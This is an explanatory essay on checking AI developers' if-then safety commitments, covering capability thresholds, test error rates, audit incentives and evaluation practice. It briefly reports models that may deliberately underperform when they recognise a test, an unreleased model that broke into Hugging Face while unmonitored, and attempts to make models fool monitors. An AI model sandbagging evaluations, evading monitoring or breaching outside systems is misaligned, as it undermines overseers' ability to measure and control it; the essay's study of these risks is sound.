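# Checking If-Then Safety Commitments for AI When the Trigger or the Response Cannot Be Fully Observed

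## What an if-then safety commitment is and which parts of it can be observed

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They write text and code, answer questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. A fairly small group of companies builds them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Nobody knows in advance exactly what a new model will be able to do, so some of the abilities that worry governments, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, could appear before anyone has prepared for them. Developers have mainly responded with conditional commitments, also called if-then commitments. In such a commitment, a developer promises that if a stated condition holds, a stated safety measure will be in place, and that it will delay development or release if it needs more time.

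An if-then safety commitment has the general form "if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place", even if that requires a delay. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, set out this form in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. The "if" part is the trigger and the "then" part is the response. The trigger is usually a capability threshold, a described level of dangerous ability at which the response is required.

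In Karnofsky's worked example, the trigger is a model that can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. Karnofsky specifies in the notes that this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise, and that a "substantial chance" might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in ways that reliably prevent even a determined user from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse. A developer that cannot do both should not release the model, or even keep it.

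If-then commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about AI can accept the same one. Someone who expects dangerous models soon can expect safeguards soon, while someone who thinks such models will never arrive can expect the commitment to require little more than some testing. But the commitment only works if someone can tell when its condition holds.

### From one company's policy to common practice

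Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on September 19, 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). Anthropic credited the framework to the researcher Paul Christiano and to ARC Evals, a testing group since renamed METR. The policy defined "AI safety levels", loosely modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models whenever it became able to build models before it could follow the safety procedures for their level.

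One trigger in that first policy concerned a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic set the threshold at a 50% success rate on a listed set of tasks. Another trigger concerned misuse, and applied if access to the model would "substantially increase" the risk of a deliberate catastrophe compared with search engines and textbooks. The misuse trigger is closer to what people fear, but it is much harder to measure.

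OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, as Anthropic (2026) recalled when it rewrote its own policy in February 2026. In May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu.ai among the signatories. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to assess whether their models had crossed them, and in the extreme case not to develop or deploy a model.

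By December 2025, twelve companies had published a safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out its thresholds and responses. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. All twelve described safeguards for released models, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only six had all four: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere had neither a capability threshold nor a halting condition, so its framework is hard to call an if-then commitment in Karnofsky's sense. For their thresholds, xAI relied on numerical benchmarks, while Microsoft chose qualitative descriptions because they are more flexible.

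Developers keep revising these documents. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework, most of which dated from 2023. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have frameworks of some kind, so a commitment that began as voluntary may have legal weight.

### Four questions about any commitment

Suppose a developer releases a new model and announces that the model has not reached the weapons threshold. A verifier (anyone other than the developer who checks such a statement) has to find out whether the trigger has occurred, who knows about it, whether the response is in place, and whether the response is good enough.

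**Has the trigger occurred?** Nobody can run the most direct test, which would be to give the model to ordinary people, ask them to make a weapon, and compare them with a group who lacked the model. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes substitutes, starting with the most expensive. Participants can try laboratory tasks that resemble the hard parts of weapons work but use a harmless stand-in. A human expert can play a future model over chat, which shows where advice helps most. The cheapest substitutes are sets of questions about biology and chemistry.

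Developers mostly use the inexpensive tests, which are deliberately easier than the real task. A model that fails them probably can't substitute for an expert adviser, but one that passes may not be able to either. Even a failure is weak evidence unless the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's full ability with better prompts, tools or extra training, which is called elicitation. Some developers therefore leave a safety margin by acting when a model gets near the threshold rather than when it has clearly crossed it. Karnofsky doubts that anyone will ever be able to rule out a dangerous capability completely.

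**Who knows about the trigger?** A test result can reach a few researchers, the whole company, a regulator or the public. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, at least 200 employees receive the full risk report, which contains the company's argument about how much risk its models pose and why. Other staff with regular clearance get a copy with minimal redactions, and the public gets a version that Anthropic may redact further. A trigger can therefore be widely known inside a company but unknown outside it, or it can occur without anybody knowing.

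**Is the response in place?** This is the most concrete of the four questions, because the answer depends on facts such as whether a filter runs on the model's traffic or whether the weights are behind the promised access controls. An outsider can partly test the filter on a public product, but only people with access to the company's systems can see how it stores the weights.

Even insiders cannot be certain that a safeguard is good enough. The usual test is red-teaming, in which people try to break the safeguard and approve it only if they fail. But Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the International AI Safety Report, warn that finding no problems does not mean the risk is low, since red teams often miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. Security is similarly hard to judge, because a single weakness can defeat otherwise strong protections. Anthropic expects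 its present safeguards against chemical and biological misuse to stay adequate, but says it cannot guarantee this against attackers who keep adapting.

### Two ways of being partly observable

A trigger or a response is partly observable when people can measure it only imperfectly, or when only some parties can see it. These problems are separate, so fixing one may do very little for the other.

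Biological risk is a clear case of poor measurement. Anthropic explained that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company called this a "zone of ambiguity" and applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

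Anthropic had full access and was still in doubt. An outside auditor might have caught a badly run test or a slanted reading of the results, but would mostly have been left with the same doubt. The remedy is better measurement: harder tests, faster trials, or a clearer idea of which result would settle the question. The problem also arises outside biology. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like.

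More testing sometimes settles whether a model has reached a threshold. In August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "critical" cybersecurity level in its framework. It kept testing Astra but paused any work on the model that did not meet tighter security requirements. A few weeks later, on September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that further evidence had convinced it that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. Anthropic's biology question, by contrast, was still open nine months after the company switched on its stricter safeguards in May 2025. The subject probably explains much of the difference, since testers can let a model attack real software and see whether it gets in, but they can't let novices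 try to build a weapon.

Redaction is an example of the access problem. Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows the company to remove material from a public risk report to protect trade secrets, public safety or privacy, or to comply with the law. The company still has the evidence, but readers of the public version may be unable to tell whether they would agree with the report's conclusions. Letting someone else see the evidence helps with this problem, whereas a better biology test would not. Anthropic therefore promises that in certain cases an outside reviewer will get a nearly complete copy and publish an assessment, including whether the redactions were reasonable.

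This promise is itself conditional. Outside review is mandatory when a report both covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", and Anthropic's own officers or governing bodies decide whether each condition holds. The policy offers some protection, since the many employees who see the full report can object, and a trust that helps oversee the company can ask for a review in any case. But if the company misjudged a model's capability, it could also put off the review that might have corrected the mistake.

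The rest of a commitment can be sorted the same way. Determining whether a trigger has occurred, or whether a safeguard is good enough, is mainly a problem of measurement. There is mainly a problem of access in who knows that the trigger has occurred and who can tell whether the safeguard exists at all. The two problems overlap, because an outsider who lacks access also measures badly.

### Models used only inside a company

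Both problems get worse when a company uses a model internally without releasing it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) collects evidence that companies already do this, sometimes for a long time before a public launch. It argues that they may have strong reasons never to release their best future systems, whose most valuable use would be AI research.

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain why models used inside a company are hard to measure. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. These versions may also be able to do things that customers' versions cannot, such as change the company's code or start training runs. A test of the public version is therefore weak evidence about the internal one. Staff can also keep retraining an internal model and connecting it to other systems,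 with no launch date to prompt a new test, so even a recent result may describe a system that no longer exists.

Outsiders also have less access to information about internal models. A released model produces evidence that the developer does not control, because users complain about it, researchers and competitors study it, and journalists write about it. An internal model produces almost none. Kwon and Casper point out that this makes oversight circular, because regulators need information to oversee these systems and can get it only through oversight.

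An incident at OpenAI shows how the two problems combine. During testing in 2026, one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki attributed this to the company underestimating what the model could do. Because the model had no public users, outsiders had little chance of noticing either the misjudgment or the lack of monitoring beforehand. OpenAI has since made monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The new system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes and adds roughly 20% to computing costs, which gives the company an incentive not to set the threshold for using it too low.

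In 2023 Anthropic had already distinguished the risks of releasing a model from the risks of merely possessing one, such as the model escaping during internal use. OpenAI's framework likewise requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. In these cases, a developer may have to respond before anyone outside the company knows the model exists.

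In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) suggest that companies disclose benchmark scores at every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They would also have companies report how long models work without human steering, how much of the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tried to make a model fool its monitors. They acknowledge that some of this could expose business strategy, and that news of a big shift toward internal use might push rivals to speed up. They therefore suggest publishing summaries and giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties. This seems a sensible way to give outsiders access to the information, but it does less to solve the problem of measurement. They note that the benchmarks they recommend may be close to saturation,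 meaning that top models all score too high for the test to tell them apart.

The companies have moved some way in this direction. Anthropic now commits to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed in public. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, not when employees begin using the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, treats internal deployment as a separate stage, with alignment tests and close monitoring. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further and called for laws that would require risk assessments before internal use. Amodei also wants independent evaluators to work inside the companies with access similar to employees'.

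### Which evidence answers which question

Most kinds of evidence bear on only one or two of the four questions. In the table, "in part" means the evidence can shift a careful reader's opinion without settling the question.

| Kind of evidence | Has the trigger occurred? | Who knows? | Is the response in place? | Is it good enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of inference and incentives | Only how to read a test result | Only when a developer gains by hiding it | No | No |
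| Capability tests on models | In part | No | No | No |
| Trials and surveys with people | In part | No | No | No |
| Outside reviewers with company access | In part | Yes | Yes, for what they may inspect | In part |
| Tests of safeguards | No | No | In part | In part |
| Public record, including incidents and insiders | In part, often late | In part | In part | Mostly when a safeguard fails |
| Computing power used in training, and other proxies | In part, indirectly | In part | No | No |
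| Technical proof of what a computer ran | No | In part | In part | No |

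## Theory: inference and incentives when measurement is imperfect

A test for a dangerous capability can miss a model that has crossed the threshold (a false negative) or flag one that has not (a false positive). We can work out how much a result should change our minds if we know roughly how often each error happens. If we also know what a developer would gain from a wrong result, we can work out how much checking is needed to deter misreporting.

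### What a test result does to the odds

Suppose a developer has trained a new model, and its experts think there is a 20% chance that the model has crossed the weapons threshold. The developer has a test that catches 70% of the models that have crossed and raises a false alarm for 10% of those that have not. These numbers are illustrative, since real tests rarely have known error rates.

Now picture 100 models in this position. About 20 have crossed the threshold, and the test catches 14 of them and misses 6. Of the 80 that have not crossed, 8 set off a false alarm and 72 pass. So 78 models get a negative result and 6 of those are dangerous, which is about 7.7%. Bayes' rule does the same calculation with probabilities. It multiplies the prior chance of each possibility by the chance of seeing the result under that possibility, and then compares the products:

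- Chance of a crossing after a negative result: (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.06 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 7.7%
- Chance of a crossing after a positive result: (0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.14 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 64%

The calculation is often easier with odds. A negative result is three times as likely from a model below the threshold (90%) as from one above it (30%), so it divides the odds of a crossing by three, from 1 to 4 down to 1 to 12. If a second, independent test is also negative, the odds fall to 1 to 36, a probability of about 2.7%.

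"Independent" here means that the second test's mistakes are unrelated to the first's. If both tests go wrong on exactly the same models, the second result adds no information, and the chance stays at 7.7% however often the developer repeats the exercise. Real pairs of tests are probably somewhere in between. If half of the missed crossings come from a blind spot that the two tests share, and their errors are otherwise independent, two negatives bring the chance down to about 5.2%.

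Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, could produce a blind spot of this kind. A model that deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test could fail ten different tests for the same reason. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) argues from a result in information theory that if every observation passes through one strategy that the model adopts under testing, all the tests together can reveal no more about the model than that strategy does.

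Kaur also calculates how much a single clean result can change someone's opinion. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1 prompt in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and a benchmark of 520 prompts finds none. The odds of the worse rate are then multiplied by 0.77, which would lower a 20% suspicion to about 16%. If the two rates were 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower it to under 2%. So a benchmark can be good evidence about common failures but nearly worthless for rare ones. If the worse rate were below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the alternative were half that, even 100,000 clean answers would not halve the odds.

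More skilful testing helps more than a longer list of prompts, provided that it distinguishes unsafe models from safe ones. Kaur gives the example of an attack that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If this attack fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. If an attack succeeds against 90% of both, its failure leaves the odds unchanged.

The example also assumes that the test catches 70% of crossings regardless of how far a model has gone past the threshold. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, drop that assumption. They rank tests by the level of danger each can detect and estimate a model's ability as the highest level it demonstrably reaches. Since a model cannot pass a test above its true level, the estimate is a lower bound. The chance of detecting a crossing is 1 − e^(−R), where R is the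 total sensitivity of the tests between the threshold and the model's true level. For a model exactly at the threshold, R is zero, so the tests never catch it. If the tests are evenly spread, a set that catches 70% of models one step past the threshold catches only about 45% of those half a step past it.

Testers should therefore usually expect to learn of a crossing late. Bova and colleagues recommend dividing effort between tests near the current frontier and tests of more severe dangers, so that a sudden jump in ability doesn't exceed what the existing tests can measure.

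### When the safeguard is worth its cost

Whether a developer should apply a safeguard depends on the stakes as well as the probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that probability is p, the safeguard costs C, and it would prevent a loss of L. Without the safeguard, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the developer pays C for certain. The safeguard is therefore worth applying whenever p × L is greater than C, or equivalently, whenever p is greater than C ÷ L.

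If the safeguard costs one twentieth of the loss it prevents, the threshold for applying it is a 5% chance. A negative result still leaves the chance at 7.7%, so the developer should apply the safeguard.

| Evidence | Chance of a crossing | Apply the safeguard at 1 to 20? |
|---|---|---|
| No test | 20% | Yes |
| One negative | 7.7% | Yes |
| Two negatives, same blind spot | 7.7% | Yes |
| Two negatives, half the misses shared | 5.2% | Yes, barely |
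| Two independent negatives | 2.7% | No |
| One positive | 64% | Yes |

Suppose each safeguard costs 1 and each unprotected crossing costs 20. Across the 100 models, a developer that adds safeguards only after positive results uses 22 safeguards and has 6 unprotected crossings, for a total cost of 142. Safeguarding every model costs 100. Running two independent tests, and skipping the safeguard only when both are negative, lowers the total to about 69. The second test is therefore worthwhile if it costs less than the roughly 31 saved compared with safeguarding every model.

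Engineers use the same rule in factories. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) describes approving a process only if its chance of failure is below the cost of a wrongful rejection divided by the combined cost of a wrongful rejection and a wrongful approval. A needless safeguard costs C, and a missing one costs L − C because the developer saves the price of the safeguard, so the ratio is again C ÷ L.

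*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) applies a similar standard to decide which capabilities deserve a commitment. The safeguards should reduce expected damage by more than they cost, including any benefits people lose while a model is delayed or restricted. Karnofsky calls this a high bar and looks for threats with a real chance of doing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of doing more than $10 billion.

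L is the loss the safeguard would prevent, which may be much less than the loss the model could cause. If a filter stops only half the attacks, the ratio in the example goes from 1 in 20 to 1 in 10, and the single negative result is then enough to justify going without the filter. Applying the rule therefore requires knowing how well the safeguard works, which is often as uncertain as the capability.

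### Who has to prove what

Written commitments rarely mention cost ratios. They are more likely to require action either when someone has shown that a model is dangerous or unless someone has shown that it is safe. Each rule amounts to choosing a value for C ÷ L.

If "shown dangerous" means more likely than not, one positive result is enough, because it puts the chance of danger at 64%. If it means 95% certain, the developer could wait for three independent positives before acting, since two bring the chance only to about 92%. But a 95% threshold makes sense only if the safeguard costs nearly as much as the catastrophe. A commitment to act unless the chance is below 5% implies that the safeguard costs one twentieth as much as the catastrophe, which seems much more plausible for a misuse filter.

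In ordinary significance testing, one hypothesis gets the benefit of the doubt until the evidence against it passes a fixed threshold. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) cites Wonnacott's 1986 argument that researchers can choose this threshold to reflect the losses from each kind of error. Researchers who set it another way still accept some trade-off between the errors, perhaps without examining it.

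The main objection to "act unless shown safe" is that it may trigger almost always. In the example, the developer applies the safeguard whether the result is positive or negative, so the test makes no difference and the commitment is in effect a standing requirement. The objection also has a political version. Looking back in February 2026, Karnofsky thought the early proposals had overestimated how willing policymakers were to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe.

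I think... 

After one negative result, a developer can honestly say only that the model is probably safe. The objection describes a fault in the test, not in the rule. If the test caught 81% of crossings instead of 70%, one negative would lower the chance of a crossing to 5%, and the result would start to affect the decision. A developer that wants to avoid the safeguard therefore has a reason to build better tests, whereas under "act when shown dangerous" it gains from weak ones. The rule also does not trigger for every model. An older, weaker model with a 1% chance of having crossed is below the threshold before anyone tests it. More expensive responses have higher thresholds. If a pause costs a third of the loss it prevents, the developer should pause after a positive result (64%) but not after a negative one (7.7%), while keeping the cheap filter on in both cases.

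Karnofsky's 2024 proposal shifts the burden of proof as models improve. As long as a model fails easy tests, those are enough to rule out a dangerous capability. The last test is a "limit eval", the hardest relevant one that anyone could run within about a year, such as having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a chemical weapon. Once a model does well on that, the developer has no practical way to rule out the capability, and so should assume a strong possibility that the model has it and act accordingly.

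### How far below the threshold to set the alarm

Models also change between tests. If a developer tests every 90 days, a model just under the threshold today could be well past it before the next test. The alarm therefore has to be set far enough below the threshold that a model just under the alarm level cannot reach the threshold before the next test.

Suppose ability doubles every 105 days and is tested every 90 days. Between tests it grows by a factor of 2^(90/105), or about 1.81. The alarm must therefore be set at 1 ÷ 1.81, or about 55%, of the threshold, because a model at that level would just reach the threshold by the next test. If the safeguard takes another 30 days to install, the alarm must be set at about 45%. With tests every 45 days and a safeguard that is ready to use, it could be set at 74%.

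Where the alarm can be set depends heavily on the growth rate. METR (2026) measures ability mainly by time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes about half the time. It found that the time horizon doubled about every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and at that pace the alarm could be set at 73%.

But an average can hide sudden jumps. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes two Claude models, released two and a half months apart, with estimated time horizons of about 5 and 12 hours. A jump of that size would take a model from just under the 55% alarm to about 1.3 times the threshold before the next 90-day test. The newer model's 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, though, so the real jump may have been much smaller or much larger.

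Errors in the level of ability matter more than errors in the growth rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. With a doubling time of 105 days, a change of that size would move the alarm threshold from 55% to between about 52% and 58%. But a systematic error in the estimates of how long the tasks take people could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. To guard against an underestimate of that size, the developer would have to lower the threshold from 55% to about 24%. If the original measurement was right, the alarm would go off about four months earlier than necessary.

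So a safety margin has drawbacks, and poor measurement makes them worse. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure, which means setting the alarm threshold even lower.

### Making compliance pay

All of this assumes that the developer wants to know the answer and will act on it. Suppose instead that it would rather save money by skipping the safeguard. An auditor checks with probability a, finds a missing safeguard with probability d, and imposes a penalty F. The developer does at least as well by complying when a × d × F is at least s, the amount it saves by not complying.

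If the auditor checks half the time and detects 70% of breaches when it checks, a developer that breaches faces a 35% chance of a penalty, so the penalty has to be about 2.9 times the saving to deter it. If the auditor checks only a tenth of the time, the penalty has to be about 14 times the saving. Actual penalties depend on the law, but when a breach is unlikely to be detected, the penalty needed may be larger than any court would impose.

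The result depends on what a developer loses when caught. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026), a party caught misreporting loses the gain it sought and also pays a penalty. With the 35% chance of detection, that penalty needs to be only about 1.9 times the gain to deter misreporting. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds other losses to the fine, so harm to a company's reputation can provide some of the deterrence.

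False accusations weaken the incentive to comply. If the auditor wrongly reports a breach in 10% of audits of compliant developers, complying reduces the chance of being penalised at an audit from 70% to 10% rather than to zero. The penalty in the example then has to rise from 2.9 to 3.3 times the saving. If the auditor accused compliant and non-compliant developers equally often, developers would have no reason to comply, however large the penalty.

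### Why larger penalties may not reduce violations

The auditor has costs and incentives too. In an inspection game, a developer decides whether to comply while an auditor decides whether to spend money on checking. The auditor would stop checking if the developer always complied, and the developer would stop complying if the auditor never checked. In equilibrium, both therefore randomize, each acting just often enough to leave the other indifferent between its two options.

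The developer is indifferent between complying and violating when the auditor checks with probability s ÷ (d × F), where s is what the developer saves by violating, d is the chance that a check detects a violation, and F is the penalty. If the saving is 1, the penalty is 5 and the detection rate is 70%, the auditor checks about 29% of the time. Doubling the penalty cuts this to 14%. The auditor is indifferent between checking and not checking when the developer violates with probability c ÷ (d × b), where c is the cost of a check and b is what the auditor gains from catching a violation. If c is 1 and b is 7, the developer violates about 20% of the time. This second formula does not include the penalty, so a larger penalty reduces how often the auditor checks but not how often the developer violates.

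*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reviews the research on this "paradox of penalties". In laboratory experiments, higher penalties reduce inspection, but people also respond to the penalty more than the theory predicts. Researchers still debate whether the paradox holds in repeated games and in games with more players. Fines can still be useful, but a regulator that pays for its own inspections may well inspect less after a large fine becomes law. A law that fixes the audit rate in advance avoids this problem, because the auditor can no longer cut back on audits.

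Better detection reduces violations in either case. In the same example, raising the detection rate from 70% to 90% lowers the violation rate from 20% to about 16%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reaches a similar conclusion using an example in which an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and recognises a faulty one 80% of the time. The auditor has a 32% chance of finding a given fault in one audit and about a 69% chance over three. Automatic checks and a focus on the riskiest controls raise these chances more cheaply than hiring more auditors.

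The 69% figure assumes that the audits are independent, as the calculation for the repeated capability test did. If one fault in five is of a kind the auditor's method never detects, three audits find a given fault only 63% of the time, and more audits can't raise that above 80%.

Researchers have already applied some of this theory to AI, for instance to check whether companies really remove people's data from a trained model. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor that weighs the fines it expects to collect against the cost of more intensive audits. It assumes that the auditor knows important facts about the model, which outsiders often don't. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives several optimal audit policies but leaves noisy or partial verification, the usual situation with capability thresholds, as an open problem.

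### When only the developer knows the facts

Economists have a standard model for agreements in which one side knows something that the other can learn only by paying for an audit. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, tried to explain why so many loans promise a fixed repayment rather than a share of the profits. The borrower knows how well the business did, but the lender finds out only if someone pays for an audit.

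Townsend showed that, without an audit, the payment cannot depend on anything that only the borrower knows. If it did, the borrower would report whichever outcome led to the smallest payment. So the borrower pays a fixed amount in ordinary times and asks for an audit, in order to pay less, only when business is bad. The reduced payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed amount, or the borrower would have no reason to ask. This arrangement looks a lot like ordinary debt, where bankruptcy serves as the audit.

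An AI commitment could work the same way, although Townsend wrote only about finance and insurance. The developer would have to apply the safeguard unless it paid for an audit that showed the model to be below the threshold. Not every model would need an audit, and the developer could not avoid the safeguard just by announcing a good test result.

Townsend also found that auditing claims of a bad year at random can work better than auditing every one. The chance of an audit can be enough to keep borrowers honest, and both sides save on audits. Townsend noted that government agencies already timed their audits of banks somewhat at random, and that the US tax authority reportedly chose some of its audits the same way.

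Townsend assumes that the borrower knows the truth and that an audit reveals it without error. Both assumptions fit AI badly. A developer with a negative test still faces a 7.7% chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and an auditor running the same test would be just as uncertain. Costly verification therefore helps much more with problems of access to evidence than with problems of measurement.

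### Facts that a court cannot establish

Economists call a fact observable but not verifiable when both sides know it but neither can prove it to a judge. For example, an experienced engineer inside a company and an outside reviewer might agree that a model gives "substantial" help with weapons, while experts could argue in court for years about what the word means. If a contract promises a safeguard when the help becomes substantial, the court may be unable to enforce it even though both sides agree that the condition has been met.

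Lenders face this problem when they cannot prove how much a borrower earned. They commonly respond by refusing to lend again, which works as long as the borrower values future loans, or by securing the right to seize an asset if the borrower misses a payment, which a court can easily verify. The equivalents for AI would be customers, staff or investors who leave a developer that breaks its commitments, and agreements that give someone else control over a release when an observable event occurs.

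A contract can also replace the disputed fact with one that is easier to prove. A court can establish whether a developer ran a named test by a certain date, whether it gave a reviewer the full results, or whether a named reviewer concluded that the model had crossed the threshold. The parties no longer have to prove the capability itself, but the commitment is only as good as the test or reviewer they picked.

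### The pressure to stay below the line

A company that sets a hard threshold has a reason to find that its model has not reached it. Karnofsky (2026), who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, gives an example in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. If Anthropic had declared a model over one of its next thresholds, for weapons or for automated AI research, the old policy would have required safeguards that included protection against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky thought the company could not achieve this in time without a pause, possibly one lasting years. The old policy would therefore have required Anthropic to stop or slow down on its own while competitors carried on.

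Declaring that a model had crossed the threshold would have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky saw little public benefit in doing so. The evidence would probably have been as ambiguous as Anthropic's biology results, in what Karnofsky calls the "grey zone", and would have persuaded few outsiders. The company was therefore under enormous pressure to conclude that its models lacked the capability or that its safeguards were on track. Karnofsky does not think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove that pressure. Under the new policy, a risk report describes the risk, and its conclusion does not automatically trigger a pause.

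In the worked example, this kind of pressure matters even if nobody lies outright. Suppose the developer explains away half of its positive results and announces that those models are below the threshold. It would then make that announcement about 89 of the 100 models, 13 of which would have crossed. An outsider who hears it should put the chance that the model has crossed at about 15%, not 7.7%. If the developer explained away every positive result, outsiders would learn nothing from the announcement and the chance would stay at 20%.

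Critics accept much of this analysis but reject the proposed solution. One commenter on Karnofsky's post argued that a company under pressure to misjudge its own models has shown that it may not be able to govern itself, and that it makes little sense to respond by committing to less. The commenter added that the conflict between commercial success and safety would remain, and would probably grow as the models improve. Karnofsky replied that feeling pressure does not mean that governance has failed. He said that people often feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that the pressure in this case was psychological rather than imposed by executives.

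The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), objects that Anthropic now promises to make a good safety argument and also decides what counts as one. A company can always find a safety argument that convinces itself if a release matters enough to it. The fixed levels were supposed to constrain Anthropic, or at least force it to admit breaking its word. Mowshowitz asks why the company would not require outside review.

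Karnofsky argues that outside review is high-stakes and new. A reviewer would see very sensitive information and could then criticise the company in public, and the company could not reply without revealing secrets. Reviewers without conflicts of interest are also hard to find, since Anthropic's employees have many friends in AI safety and may become major donors to the nonprofits that could do the work. Karnofsky still wanted regular reviews as soon as possible, but did not want to make them mandatory until models reached a very high level of capability.

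In terms of the compliance inequality, Karnofsky's solution lowers what a company gains by misjudging its models, because the company loses less by admitting a crossing. The critics instead want to raise the chance that someone catches the misjudgment. Lowering the stakes does make it easier for a company to be honest, but it does so by removing much of the response that the commitment was meant to secure. The critics seem to have the better argument about bias, since an outside judge can remove the company's stake in the answer and leave the promise intact. Outsiders do sometimes reach firm conclusions of their own. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as thinking that Anthropic's threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research had apparently already been crossed. But an impartial reviewer with the same test and the same negative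 result would still be in the grey zone, with a 7.7% chance of a crossing, and would need a rule about who bears the burden of proof.

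## Capability tests run on the models

The worked examples assumed that the test catches 70% of dangerous models. People who test real models don't know what share their tests catch. They choose some tasks, count how many the model completes, and judge from that whether it has the ability the threshold describes.

### From a threat to a score

A test begins with a threat model, which describes who might do harm, what they would be trying to achieve and which steps they would need an AI model for. OpenAI's framework gives testers a fairly specific threat model for cybersecurity. OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model reaches the "Critical" level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

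Testers need tasks that can stand in for the threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, at first adapted public "capture the flag" challenges, which are self-contained hacking puzzles. According to *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), these puzzles were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and hardly represented the monitoring that real defenders use. AISI therefore started building cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours.

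METR's time-horizon test uses many separate tasks instead, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026 METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR usually measures a task's difficulty by paying skilled professionals to attempt it and averaging the times of those who succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says these times are probably too long, because the hired professionals know less about the project than an employee doing the same work would.

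The next step is elicitation, in which testers connect the model to a scaffold, software that gives it tools and returns the results. METR tries out scaffolds on a small set of practice tasks and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability before running the real test on a separate, larger set. If testers used the same tasks for both stages, they could end up tuning the setup to those tasks, and the score would overstate how well the model does on others.

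METR runs each task six times, which makes about 1,000 runs in total. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated, and METR also checks whether the model had a large enough budget. It then fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

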